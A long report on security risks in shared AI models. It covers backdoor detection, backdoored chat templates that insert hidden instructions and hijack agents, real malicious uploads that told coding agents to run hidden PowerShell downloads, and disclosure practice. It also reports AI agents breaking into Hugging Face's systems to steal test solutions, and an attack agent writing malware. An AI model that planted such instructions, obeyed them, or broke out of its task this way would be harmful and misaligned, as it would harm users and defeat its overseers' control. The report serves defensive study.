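Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training examples. It extracts text from the model, looks for recurring strings, and tests them as possible triggers, without needing to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

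This is a strong result, but the test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. At that rate, the scanner would be useless on a hub with millions of models. It may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the underlying idea on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the backdoor.

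Hughes and colleagues tried a simpler search. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, then inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts to see which most often caused the harmful behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger step by step never recovered the real one. They produced phrases that would have made the model misbehave even if no trigger had been planted.

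Including the real trigger in the list made the task much easier. A defender could test every token in a model's vocabulary, but this kind of search soon becomes impractical for longer triggers. The same 24,000 tokens would give 576 million two-token candidates.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that an attacker can poison a model so that it writes insecure code without any trigger. BAIT, a scanner that looks for the harmful output instead of the trigger, produced both false positives and false negatives when tested on this kind of attack.

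It may be easier to catch a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes monitors that use a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. They scored above 99 per cent on AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. But they were tested on models that researchers had built for the purpose. TrojAI, a US government research programme, spent years detecting and removing backdoors, and its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that the problem is still difficult and needs more research.

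### Instructions that the user never sees

An attacker can also control a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A chat template normally adds text to what the model reads, so an attacker can edit the template to add more. Pillar Security described this attack in July 2025 and warned that a repository can display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a different one. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack.

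In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested backdoored chat templates on 18 models from seven families. They added fewer than ten lines to each template. The added lines check whether the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, such as "please answer precisely". If it does, the template inserts a hidden instruction ahead of the application's own instructions. Otherwise, the model receives the same text as with a clean template.

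The researchers compared clean and altered templates, with and without the trigger phrase. Only the combination of an altered template and a trigger had a large effect:

| Test | No attack | Altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | 90% | 15% |
| Answers with the attacker's link, visible | 0% | 90% |
| Answers with the link in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
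| Answers with the link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| Agent tasks hijacked, GPT-OSS-20B | Under 1% | 69% |
| Agent tasks hijacked, Mistral-8B | Under 1% | 61% |
| Agent tasks hijacked, Qwen3-8B | Under 1% | 19% |

The wrong answers were hard to spot. One model, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted his son to become, said a doctor instead of a priest. Qwen3-8B's low attack success rate in the agent tests isn't very reassuring either. In most failed attacks, the model focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning, rather than refusing the hidden instruction.

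The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models using four *inference engines* (programs that run a model): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The success rates differed by less than 5 per cent on average, because every engine applies the template before the model receives any input.

The researchers also attacked two widely used agents. In all four trials that included the trigger, a web-browsing agent sent a shopper's card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. A programming agent, asked to make an application "production ready", added a link to an outside script without mentioning it.

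Defences against *prompt injection* (malicious instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads) did little to stop the attack. They check outside material, but the template places its instruction among the system's own instructions. In a second set of agent tests, one defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83 to 36 per cent, but the agent could no longer complete any ordinary task. A sandbox doesn't help either, because the template only adds text, as it is designed to do.

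Text files other than templates matter too. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, changed the output of fifteen models by altering the scripts and configuration files around them. But those scripts are ordinary code, so this is closer to a conventional software attack.

Unlike weights, templates are easy to read. According to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face's roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026, so a small team could read them all. A user can also compare a template with the original developer's version, although many differences will be legitimate changes. Pillar Security argues that the real problem is people not yet treating templates as code that matters for security. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded a model with a malicious template, Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning.

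### The attacks of November 2026

The five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found for the security site Malspark appear to be the first real attacks of this kind on Hugging Face. They came from two accounts.

An account named Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests, and hid a Windows trojan named ollie after the last weights in each file. Inference engines read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists, so the models ran normally. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the models' templates were clean when the account uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November. On 26 November, the account replaced the templates with ones that added an instruction to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool.

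If a user copied and ran that command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the trojan. Once running, ollie could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam images, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model to target coding agents. When the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it did.

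The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads and the other three for 482, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The number of infected machines is unknown and probably much smaller. People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the trojan but not the instruction that would lead them to start it. The others could be infected only if they ran the command themselves or let an agent run one.

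By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick found that one of the timdedid files was still available from Ollama, which also distributes models and where the file had 173 downloads.

The Safetensors format would have blocked part of the Mir2k attack. A Safetensors file lists the size and position of every array of numbers, and the loader rejects the file if the arrays don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program. But a model in this format keeps its chat template in a separate text file, which the loader doesn't check. An attacker could still add hidden instructions there, and the timdedid attack would have worked just as well.

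### Checking a model against its source

An attacker can hide a backdoor well in ordinary software, as someone did in xz, but a reviewer who looks in the right place can read it. A reviewer can also read a malicious chat template, but cannot read a backdoor in a model's weights.

Ordinary software can also be checked by rebuilding it from source (a *reproducible build*). For a model, this would mean training it again, which is rarely possible even for someone who can afford it. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that developers often don't disclose exactly what data they used, and that the datasets are far too large for people to inspect.

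Even repeating the training exactly would show only that the weights came from the stated data. If that data contained poisoned documents, the new model would have the same backdoor. In the largest training runs by Souly and colleagues, a reviewer would have needed to find 250 poisoned documents among roughly 155 million, assuming the clean ones were about as long as the poisoned ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the developer would prove mathematically that it had carried out the agreed training correctly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their strongest attack changes only those. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training. It would help only customers who had agreed on the training method beforehand, not someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

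### Have attackers used backdoored weights?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals backdooring the weights of a shared model. Criminals on Hugging Face have preferred ordinary malware. The fake OpenAI model that HiddenLayer discovered used a Python script to fetch a password-stealing program, and the Mir2k templates were only a way to deliver a conventional trojan.

It makes sense that attackers prefer hidden code to backdoored weights. A password stealer works on a great many computers, and the attacker benefits immediately. A backdoor in the weights is useful to the attacker only if the victim uses the model for something valuable and the trigger reaches the model. It also takes more skill to plant and may not work.

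But the absence of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because Hugging Face's scanners don't check for learned behaviour. A planted backdoor might show up in an application's logs as the same strange output whenever a certain phrase appeared, or in a public training set as a group of documents that all pair an odd phrase with similar text. With a derivative model, researchers could compare its weights with those of the original and look for changes that the stated fine-tuning doesn't explain. Attackers also make mistakes. According to ThreatRoundup, the AI agent that published a fake Llama model tested its malware on itself and leaked its own keys.

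Researchers can also search for hidden behaviour directly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs* describes a method that identified politically sensitive topics in China as the biggest anomaly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. The paper attributes this to censorship that the developers deliberately added after the initial training. The behaviour appeared only on certain subjects, though it wasn't an attack.

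Malicious chat templates were also known only from demonstrations until the Mir2k and timdedid models appeared, about sixteen months after Pillar Security first described the technique.

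## How do malicious contributions and impostor uploads get in?

Most packages and models on public sites have hardly any users, so an attacker who uploads a malicious one still has to get people to download it. In ordinary software, an attacker can join a project that already has users, while on Hugging Face, attackers more often publish a new repository that people mistake for someone else's.

### The xz backdoor

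XZ Utils is a set of programs for compressing files, and its library, liblzma, is part of nearly every Linux system. One developer, Lasse Collin, maintained the project for years without pay. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes to its mailing list.

In spring 2022, other people on the list started complaining about slow progress. Two of them, using the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, pressed Collin to add another maintainer. Neither name had any known history elsewhere, so investigators suspect that whoever was behind Jia Tan also invented them. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby, that long-term mental health problems had limited his work on it, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Jia Tan could change the code directly by January 2023 and published a release that March.

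In February 2024, more than two years after first contributing, Jia Tan hid the backdoor in two compressed test files in the repository. Compression libraries are tested on such files, including deliberately damaged ones, and nobody expects to be able to read them. Jia Tan put the script that started unpacking the hidden code only in the *release archive*, the bundle of source code that Linux distributions download. When a distribution such as Debian or Fedora built the package, the script extracted machine code from the test files and inserted it into liblzma.

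The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH doesn't normally use liblzma, but several distributions had modified it to work with another part of the system that loads liblzma. On those machines, the backdoor replaced a function that checks keys during login. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands without an account.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. While measuring the speed of a database, he noticed that failed SSH logins used a lot of processor time, and that a login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to liblzma and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first malicious release. By then the backdoor had reached test editions of several distributions but hardly any stable ones. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

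### What reviewers can and can't see

A reviewer on GitHub sees which lines a pull request adds and removes. Review catches harmful changes fairly well when they are in readable code and someone independent looks at them. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel developers a few patches that fixed a minor problem while adding a flaw. They presented the experiment as evidence that attackers can introduce flaws this way, but the kernel's technical advisory board later reviewed the patches and concluded that the developers had rejected or ignored all the faulty ones.

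Review could do much less to stop the xz attack. Jia Tan was a maintainer, so nobody else had to approve the changes. The test files were unreadable, and someone who carefully read every commit would not have seen the script, which was only in the release archive. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed it, as a similar comparison did in the Ultralytics attack. But xz's archives normally contained automatically generated files that weren't in the repository, so an extra script didn't look strange.

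Jia Tan made another change in plain view, adding a stray full stop to a short test program that checks whether the machine supports Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. The full stop prevented the test program from compiling, so one of the project's two build systems always left out the Landlock protection. A reviewer could have caught the full stop, but it would have looked like a typing mistake.

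As with the xz test files, nobody can review model weights by reading them. When someone proposes new weights for a model on Hugging Face, the owner sees that a large file has changed, along with its size and *hash* (a short fingerprint computed from the contents). The owner can run the new version to check that it still answers well, but a backdoor that waits for a trigger would pass that check.

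### Uploading under a borrowed name

Few people propose changes to a model's weights, so few people have to review them. Programmers can't merge two people's edits to weights line by line, as they can with source code. Usually one team trains a model, and anyone who wants to improve it publishes a derivative model under their own account, without needing a maintainer's approval.

An impostor upload needs a believable name. A Hugging Face model's full name begins with its owner's account name, so an outsider can't publish under OpenAI's account but can open one with an official-sounding name and copy everything else. The impostor that HiddenLayer found in May 2026 did this with a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Its script installed a password stealer that also took cryptocurrency wallets and disguised a scheduled task as a Microsoft Edge update.

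That repository reached Hugging Face's trending list, and its page showed 244,000 downloads. Its download and like counts are poor evidence of how many people it deceived. The news site Claw Times reports that HiddenLayer thought the download count might be inflated, and that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated. HiddenLayer also found other repositories with the same malicious loader, and overlaps with a campaign of look-alike packages on npm.

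An impostor can even use the name of a model that people are still waiting for. After DeepSeek-R1 became popular, someone published a "DeepSeek-R2" from an account named dtonala. Peles reports in *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* that it delivered XMRig, the mining program that the Ultralytics attackers also used. The file format should have made users suspicious, because DeepSeek publishes its official models as Safetensors and this one was a PyTorch file.

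Some attackers make little effort to choose a convincing name. The reverse-shell model that Ali and Case's tool detected was called LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, which sounds like a private experiment. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), its files presented it as a Qwen2 language model, and it connected victims' machines to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. It was still downloaded, although some of the downloads may have come from automated scanners or collectors.

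Repository names on Hugging Face include the owner's account, which gives users some protection that PyPI users lack. PyPI package names don't include the publisher, so someone who types "dajngo" has no account name to check. But the account name helps only people who know which account is the right one. Even a company's employees can get this wrong. In one demonstration, a security researcher registered a Hugging Face organisation in a company's name, and employees joined it and uploaded private models. As the organisation's owner, the researcher could read and change all of them, and put a remote-control program into one.

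Other criminals use the hub without pretending to offer a model. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes pages on both sites that led players looking for cheats to a password-stealing program. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an npm package that contained malware. Its operator first stored malicious programs on Hugging Face and later put stolen data in private datasets there. Attackers have used GitHub in similar ways for years. Companies are unlikely to block either site if their developers need it for work.

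### Re-registering an abandoned name

An attacker can take over a real name that its owner has given up. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this attack in 2025 and calls it *model namespace reuse*. If a company deletes its Hugging Face account, somebody else can register the same account name, create a repository with the old model's name, and upload different files. Any program that still downloads the model by name will then get the attacker's version.

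The change is harder to notice if the company first transferred the model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so programs keep working and their developers have no reason to update them. Once someone re-registers the old account and creates a repository there, the redirect stops and the same programs load that person's files.

The model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services included Hugging Face models whose original accounts no longer existed. Researchers at Unit 42 registered the names of such deleted accounts, uploaded models that opened a reverse shell, and gained access to the environment where each cloud service ran the model. They reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and Google began checking its catalogue daily for models without an owner. Unit 42 warned that anyone who identifies a model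 by name alone was still vulnerable.

In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel examined 50,000 leading open-source projects on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's Transformers library. They report that 99 per cent of the projects they analysed loaded models in a way that would let someone substitute another model unnoticed. A developer can prevent this by specifying a commit, since a newly created repository won't contain the old commit and the download will fail. The 99 per cent figure measures how common this careless habit is, but most of these projects presumably use models whose owners still have their accounts, so an attacker would have to break into the owner's account to exploit it.

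Attackers can also reuse old names on ordinary software sites. GitHub also redirects requests after an owner renames an account, and it now retires the names of popular repositories because people were re-registering old names. This protects only repositories cloned more than 100 times in the week before the change, so less popular ones remain exposed. PyPI lets people reuse the name of a deleted project. In 2024, JFrog estimated that attackers could take over about 22,000 packages this way, and found that someone had already done it to pingdomv3. The model hub has weaker protection against name reuse than GitHub.

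### Changing someone else's model

Anyone can open a pull request on a public model, but the owner has to accept it before it changes what users normally download. There seems to be no documented case of a stranger persuading the owner of a popular model to accept malicious weights. The best-known risk of this kind came from a Hugging Face service meant to make models safer.

When a user gave the service the name of a model, it loaded the model's pickle file, saved the weights as Safetensors, and sent them to the model's owner in a pull request from an account named SFconvertbot. In February 2024, HiddenLayer pointed out that loading an attacker's pickle would run the attacker's code inside the service. That code could copy SFconvertbot's access token and use it to send pull requests to any public model on the site. It could also tamper with other models during conversion.

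Owners had good reason to accept such a request. SFconvertbot had already sent more than 42,000 of them, including to Google and Microsoft repositories, and the new format was an improvement. To check the converted file, an owner would have had to compare every number with the original. A short program can do this, but most people would not think to do it. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that the vulnerability was in one of Hugging Face's own security features. HiddenLayer had no evidence that criminals used the vulnerability.

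An attacker who has an owner's access token with write permission can change files directly, without a pull request. In late 2023, the company Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for tokens that people had accidentally left in public code. It found 1,681 that still worked, giving access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission. Lasso Security could have altered widely used models from Meta's Llama family and from the research groups BigScience and EleutherAI.

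Six months later, Hugging Face announced that someone might have gained access to secrets, including tokens, that users had stored in their Spaces, the applications that run on its servers. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company revoked a number of tokens and told the affected users, but didn't say how many there were. It also advised everyone to switch to *fine-grained* tokens, which a user can limit to particular repositories so that a thief who steals one can't alter any others.

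Stolen tokens are just as useful against packages, as the LiteLLM attacks showed. According to The Next Web (2026), attackers also hijacked the npm package for the password manager Bitwarden's command-line tool for 90 minutes in the spring of 2026, and PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, for 42 minutes. There are many such cases for packages, but mostly demonstrations by researchers for popular models. One possible reason is that a malicious package release runs on thousands of machines within the hour, whereas replacing a model's Safetensors file wouldn't run any code.

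### Fake Qwen, Llama and Mistral models

Impostor uploads continued through the autumn of 2026. In October, Pluto Security reported a campaign of fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency, as the fake DeepSeek-R2 had done. The 24 November campaign, in which an AI agent published a fake Llama model, was more unusual because the agent apparently also wrote and tested the malware.

According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's report, the agent was ARTEX, a system for carrying out attacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. JFrog could not identify the person directing it. The agent's first upload was named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", as if it were a fine-tuned version of Meta's small Llama model, like those thousands of hobbyists make. Anyone, not just Meta, could plausibly publish such a model, so users can't catch the impostor by checking which account owns it.

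The fake model had three ways to start its malware: the custom loading code, two malicious pickle files, and a chat template written to escape its sandbox. PyTorch's default settings block the pickles and Transformers' sandbox stops the template, but some other programs run templates without that protection.

The malware collected passwords and keys from the machine's environment variables, along with any Kubernetes token, and uploaded them to a repository the attacker had created on Hugging Face. A company that watches for connections to suspicious servers would have seen only traffic to a site its developers use every day. Uploading required a token with write access, which the agent had put in the malware, where anyone who opened the file could read it.

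Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. These showed that the agent was also running a phishing server. Over the next five hours, the agent published nine malformed repositories to probe how Hugging Face's software loads tokenizers. It also changed its account name from a string of letters and digits to what looked like a person's name. Then it released "mistral-7b-utterance", which had no pickle files for a scanner to flag and drew no warning from Hugging Face. This model checked for settings that seem to belong to one specific platform for running models, so the agent may have been targeting a particular victim.

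Of the 13 repositories that Hugging Face disabled that day, only two were fake models. Nine were tests, and two were empty repositories for storing stolen data. Jia Tan needed more than two years to get a backdoor into xz, while this agent published two malicious models in a few hours. But xz was already on its way to a large share of the world's Linux servers, whereas a new model from an unknown account starts with no users. The speed matters mainly because an attacker can repeat the attempt under many names until one attracts downloads.

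### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

A fake model or a stolen token affects one repository or organisation at a time, but someone who controlled Hugging Face's own systems could, in principle, alter any model on the site. They could also alter libraries such as Transformers, which would reach people regardless of which model they used. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got far enough into those systems to make this a practical concern. The agents were apparently trying to steal the test's solutions.

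The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in with a malicious dataset. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which describes two attacks on the program that automatically processes uploaded datasets. First, the agents used a feature of HDF5, a format for numerical data, that lets a file refer to data stored elsewhere. They pointed it at the server's own files, and the program returned them, including secrets, tokens and part of its source code. Second, they put a malicious template in the dataset's configuration, which ran commands on the server. The template was written in Jinja2, the language that GGUF chat templates also use.

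From there the agents took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They entered the company's production systems on 11 July, and the company shut them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, said the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It had also checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. The longer account of 27 July added that the agents had opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test. The only other customer records the agents read were technical data about searches on the dataset server.

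The break-in extended beyond the small number of datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which reviews Hugging Face's findings, notes that the agents also reached an internal database and a small set of the company's source code repositories, and obtained write permissions. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one secret object that held 136 keys. The company found no unauthorised commit, package or container image that had gone out to users.

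Public models appear to have stayed intact, but that may be due as much to the agents' aims as to the company's defences. The agents were looking for answers to a test and had no obvious use for an altered model. An intruder who wanted to put a backdoor into a popular library might have used the write permissions to do so. The finding also relies on Hugging Face's own review of the logs, done with help from outside specialists.

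Hugging Face closed both routes through the dataset processor, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the credentials that the agents had accessed. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The company also reported the break-in to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens.

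### Break-ins at GitHub and the package registries

Package registries are also single points of failure, and intruders have broken into some of them. The closest parallel to the Hugging Face attack is from January 2013, when someone uploaded a package to RubyGems, the registry for the language Ruby, with a description file that ran commands on the registry's server. Volunteers compared the packages on RubyGems with copies on independent mirrors and found no alterations. The Hugging Face attack thirteen years later was much the same, although the company's disclosure calls AI platforms "uniquely exposed" through their data processing.

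In April 2022, an attacker used stolen tokens to download private repositories from GitHub, including some that belonged to npm, which GitHub owns. The attacker used a key from those repositories to get into npm's cloud storage and take the names, email addresses and scrambled passwords of about 100,000 users. GitHub concluded that the attacker hadn't changed any published packages. A few months earlier, GitHub had fixed a flaw that would have let anyone publish a new version of any npm package. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw since September 2020, but it couldn't check earlier because the flaw was older than its logs.

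PyPI came close to a similar incident. In 2024, JFrog found a PyPI administrator's GitHub token inside a public Docker image, where it had been for more than a year. The token gave control over the repositories of PyPI and the Python language. The administrator revoked it within minutes of JFrog's report, and PyPI found no sign of misuse.

These cases don't show that a model hub is more likely to be broken into than a registry, but Hugging Face does more with strangers' uploads. A registry mainly stores and distributes packages, whereas Hugging Face also processes datasets, has converted models between formats, and runs users' applications. GitHub runs strangers' code too, through GitHub Actions, so it also has to isolate that code.

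The RubyGems check would also be harder to repeat on Hugging Face. Many people have copies of a popular model and could compare hashes, but few if any outsiders have copies of all three million repositories. For a little-used model, the only other copy may be on its author's computer.

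## What happens when a flaw in a shared AI asset is made public?

The discovery that a package or model is unsafe protects other users only if they hear about it and can act on it. Ordinary open-source software has an established process for this, which works well for bugs in AI libraries but poorly for malicious models and harmful learned behaviour.

### How maintainers disclose an ordinary bug

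Suppose a researcher finds that a Python package lets strangers read files on a server. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the researcher first tells the maintainers privately, for example through GitHub's private advisory form, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before there is a fix.

The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. The US non-profit MITRE maintains the list, but many other organisations, called *CVE Numbering Authorities* (CNAs), can assign identifiers, usually for their own products. OpenAI (2025), for example, aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and often reserves an identifier once it has confirmed the flaw. The identifier stays private until disclosure. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers for software that it distributes but not for flaws on its own servers, presumably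 because it can fix those without any action from users. Many CVE records also include a severity score from 0 to 10 under a system named CVSS.

The maintainers release a corrected version and publish an *advisory* that says which versions are affected. The advisory format in OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* ties each flaw to exact package versions or commits, so a program can compare it with a project's list of dependencies. GitHub marks an advisory as reviewed after checking that it is valid and names the affected package. Its Dependabot service then notifies projects that depend on the package and have turned alerts on. GitHub also copies records from the US government's vulnerability database without reviewing them, and these trigger no alerts. Even for ordinary software, the warning reaches people only after someone has matched the flaw to a package.

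### The Keras reports

The disclosure of the six loading flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found in Keras and Skops mostly followed this process. The researchers reported the first Keras flaw privately, and it became CVE-2025-1550, with a severity score of 7.3. Keras 3.9 fixed it. Hugging Face then announced new detection rules from Protect AI and cited this CVE as an example of what they could detect, so the disclosure also helped people who hadn't upgraded.

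The second report showed how to bypass that fix by misusing functions inside Keras. It received two identifiers. CVE-2025-8747 covers downloading arbitrary files, which a JFrog researcher had reported independently, and CVE-2025-9906 covers turning off Keras's safe_mode protection.

The third flaw was that Keras silently ignored safe_mode when loading its older file format. Google's Open Source Security Team, which coordinates reports for Google-affiliated projects, marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team told Digregorio and colleagues that, because of the second report, it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" any more. A security boundary is a protection whose failure counts as a vulnerability, so under this decision bypassing safe_mode is not a security flaw that needs fixing.

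Google's team added that the Keras developers might disagree, and they did. After the researchers sent them a private advisory on GitHub, the developers extended the protections to the older format in version 3.11.3. Google assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-9905.

Google reasonably doubted that Python could ever load untrusted models safely. But a user who wrote "safe_mode=True" got neither the protection nor a warning, which the developers could fix. They did so only because the researchers tried a second route after the first refusal. The Skops reports went more smoothly. The maintainers worked with the researchers on the fixes, released two in version 0.12.0, and accepted the researchers' own proposal for the third in 0.13.0.

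A CVE for a library can also cover attacks that arrive through models. CVE-2026-5241, listed by NVD, and CVE-2026-4372, covered in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026), are both assigned to the Transformers library. Exploiting either one requires a malicious model repository. Assigning the CVE to the library makes sense because one library update stops every model that uses the flaw, while removing one malicious model leaves the attacker free to upload another.

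### A malicious model gets no advisory

A package written to do harm has no flaw for a maintainer to fix. GitHub says such packages are usually taken down and aren't eligible for a CVE, so it publishes separate malware advisories, which also trigger Dependabot alerts. OSV also lists malicious packages, under identifiers that begin with "MAL-". For example, on 4 August 2026 it published *MAL-2026-11705* for @or-sdk/knowledge-models, an npm package infected by the worm that started with Keyv and Cacheable. OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* shows how to check a package name and version against these records with a short command.

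Despite its name, "knowledge-models" is on the list because it is an npm package. Individual models on Hugging Face don't seem to appear on any of the main lists:

| List | What it covers | Individual malicious models? | How users find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Flaws in products | No | Through advisories and security tools |
| GitHub Advisory Database | Flaws and malware in packages | No | Automatic alerts to dependent projects |
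| OSV | Flaws and malware in packages | Apparently not | Tools that query the database |
| Protect AI's database | Scan results for Hugging Face models | Yes | By looking up the model |

GitHub's malware advisories now cover eight package ecosystems, including npm and PyPI, but no model hubs. OpenSSF's *OSV Schema* has an older list, from December 2024, of OSV's sources. They ranged from Linux distributions to Python packages and also included no model hubs.

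This gap exists mainly because no organisation publishes vulnerability records for Hugging Face models and no tool checks them. Existing standards can already identify the models. The OSV format can record the commit hashes of Hugging Face repositories, and the package URL standard, a common way to write package names, has a form for Hugging Face models. A tool that checked the records would also need to know which models a project uses. A project declares its packages in a file that Dependabot can read, but it may name a model only in the middle of a Python program.

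Hugging Face puts a warning on a malicious model or removes it, but neither step alerts people who have already downloaded it. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) reports that the fake OpenAI model is no longer on the site. There is no public sign that Hugging Face told those who had downloaded it, and it could not have reached all of them, because people can download public models without an account. When secrets may have leaked from Spaces in 2024, the company did contact the affected users, but they all had accounts.

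Removal can also look like an ordinary fault. A program that requests a deleted model gets an error that the repository doesn't exist, which a typo could also cause. A program that already has the files on disk may keep using them without any error.

### Harmful behaviour has no obvious owner

Suppose the hospital discovers that its summariser leaves out drug allergies whenever a note contains a certain phrase. If the hospital downloaded a quantized copy of a fine-tuned version of somebody else's model, any of three publishers could have introduced the flaw. Each publisher could correct only their own copy, probably by retraining it.

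Severity is also hard to score. CVSS scores are based on what an attacker needs to exploit a flaw and how much the flaw damages a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. These criteria don't easily fit a model that gives dangerous advice once in every fifty conversations, or a phrase that bypasses a model's refusals on some topics but not others.

Most organisations that assign CVEs have so far excluded such behaviour from the CVE system. OpenAI's policy excludes *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and hallucinations, and directs people who find them to other reporting channels. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft guide to AI flaws whose authors stressed that most problems lie in the applications that use models.

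NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. If an attacker can extract data by sending crafted queries, the website is at fault for passing them on, and the database has worked as designed. Likewise, an application should control who can query its model and filter the model's output. The post's two tests for a model-level CVE are whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. Almost every model can be jailbroken, so a CVE for each would only repeat a known fact.

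The post makes one possible exception, for deliberately backdoored weights, because such a backdoor is reproducible and belongs to a particular file. Even then, according to the post, checking where the file came from is preferable.

A vulnerability identifier tied to a model file's hash would let everyone with the same file recognise that it is flawed, even if nobody could repair it. Most of them would only need to know that they should stop using the model. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* goes further and proposes building standards for AI vulnerabilities into the CVE system, partly because attacks on a model's behaviour can stay hidden for a long time. But those standards wouldn't settle who is responsible for a model that several people have modified.

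Developers discuss many more security problems than reach the CVE list. Nguyen and colleagues searched about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and GitHub. Only about 1 per cent contained an explicit security term, but a classifier they trained marked 14 per cent as related to security. The 14 per cent figure is rough because they tested the classifier on just 100 posts. They report that these discussions are growing far faster than CVE reports, though many of them would never qualify for a CVE. More worryingly, they found that developers seldom offered one another concrete solutions to problems with models and data.

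### Proposals for reporting model flaws

In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre of MIT and researchers from more than a dozen institutions proposed a system for reporting AI flaws. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes it as a way for outsiders to report flaws and track whether developers deal with them. The researchers wanted standard report forms, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a way to send one report to every developer it concerns. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding flaws, backed the plan and added that payments would encourage reporting.

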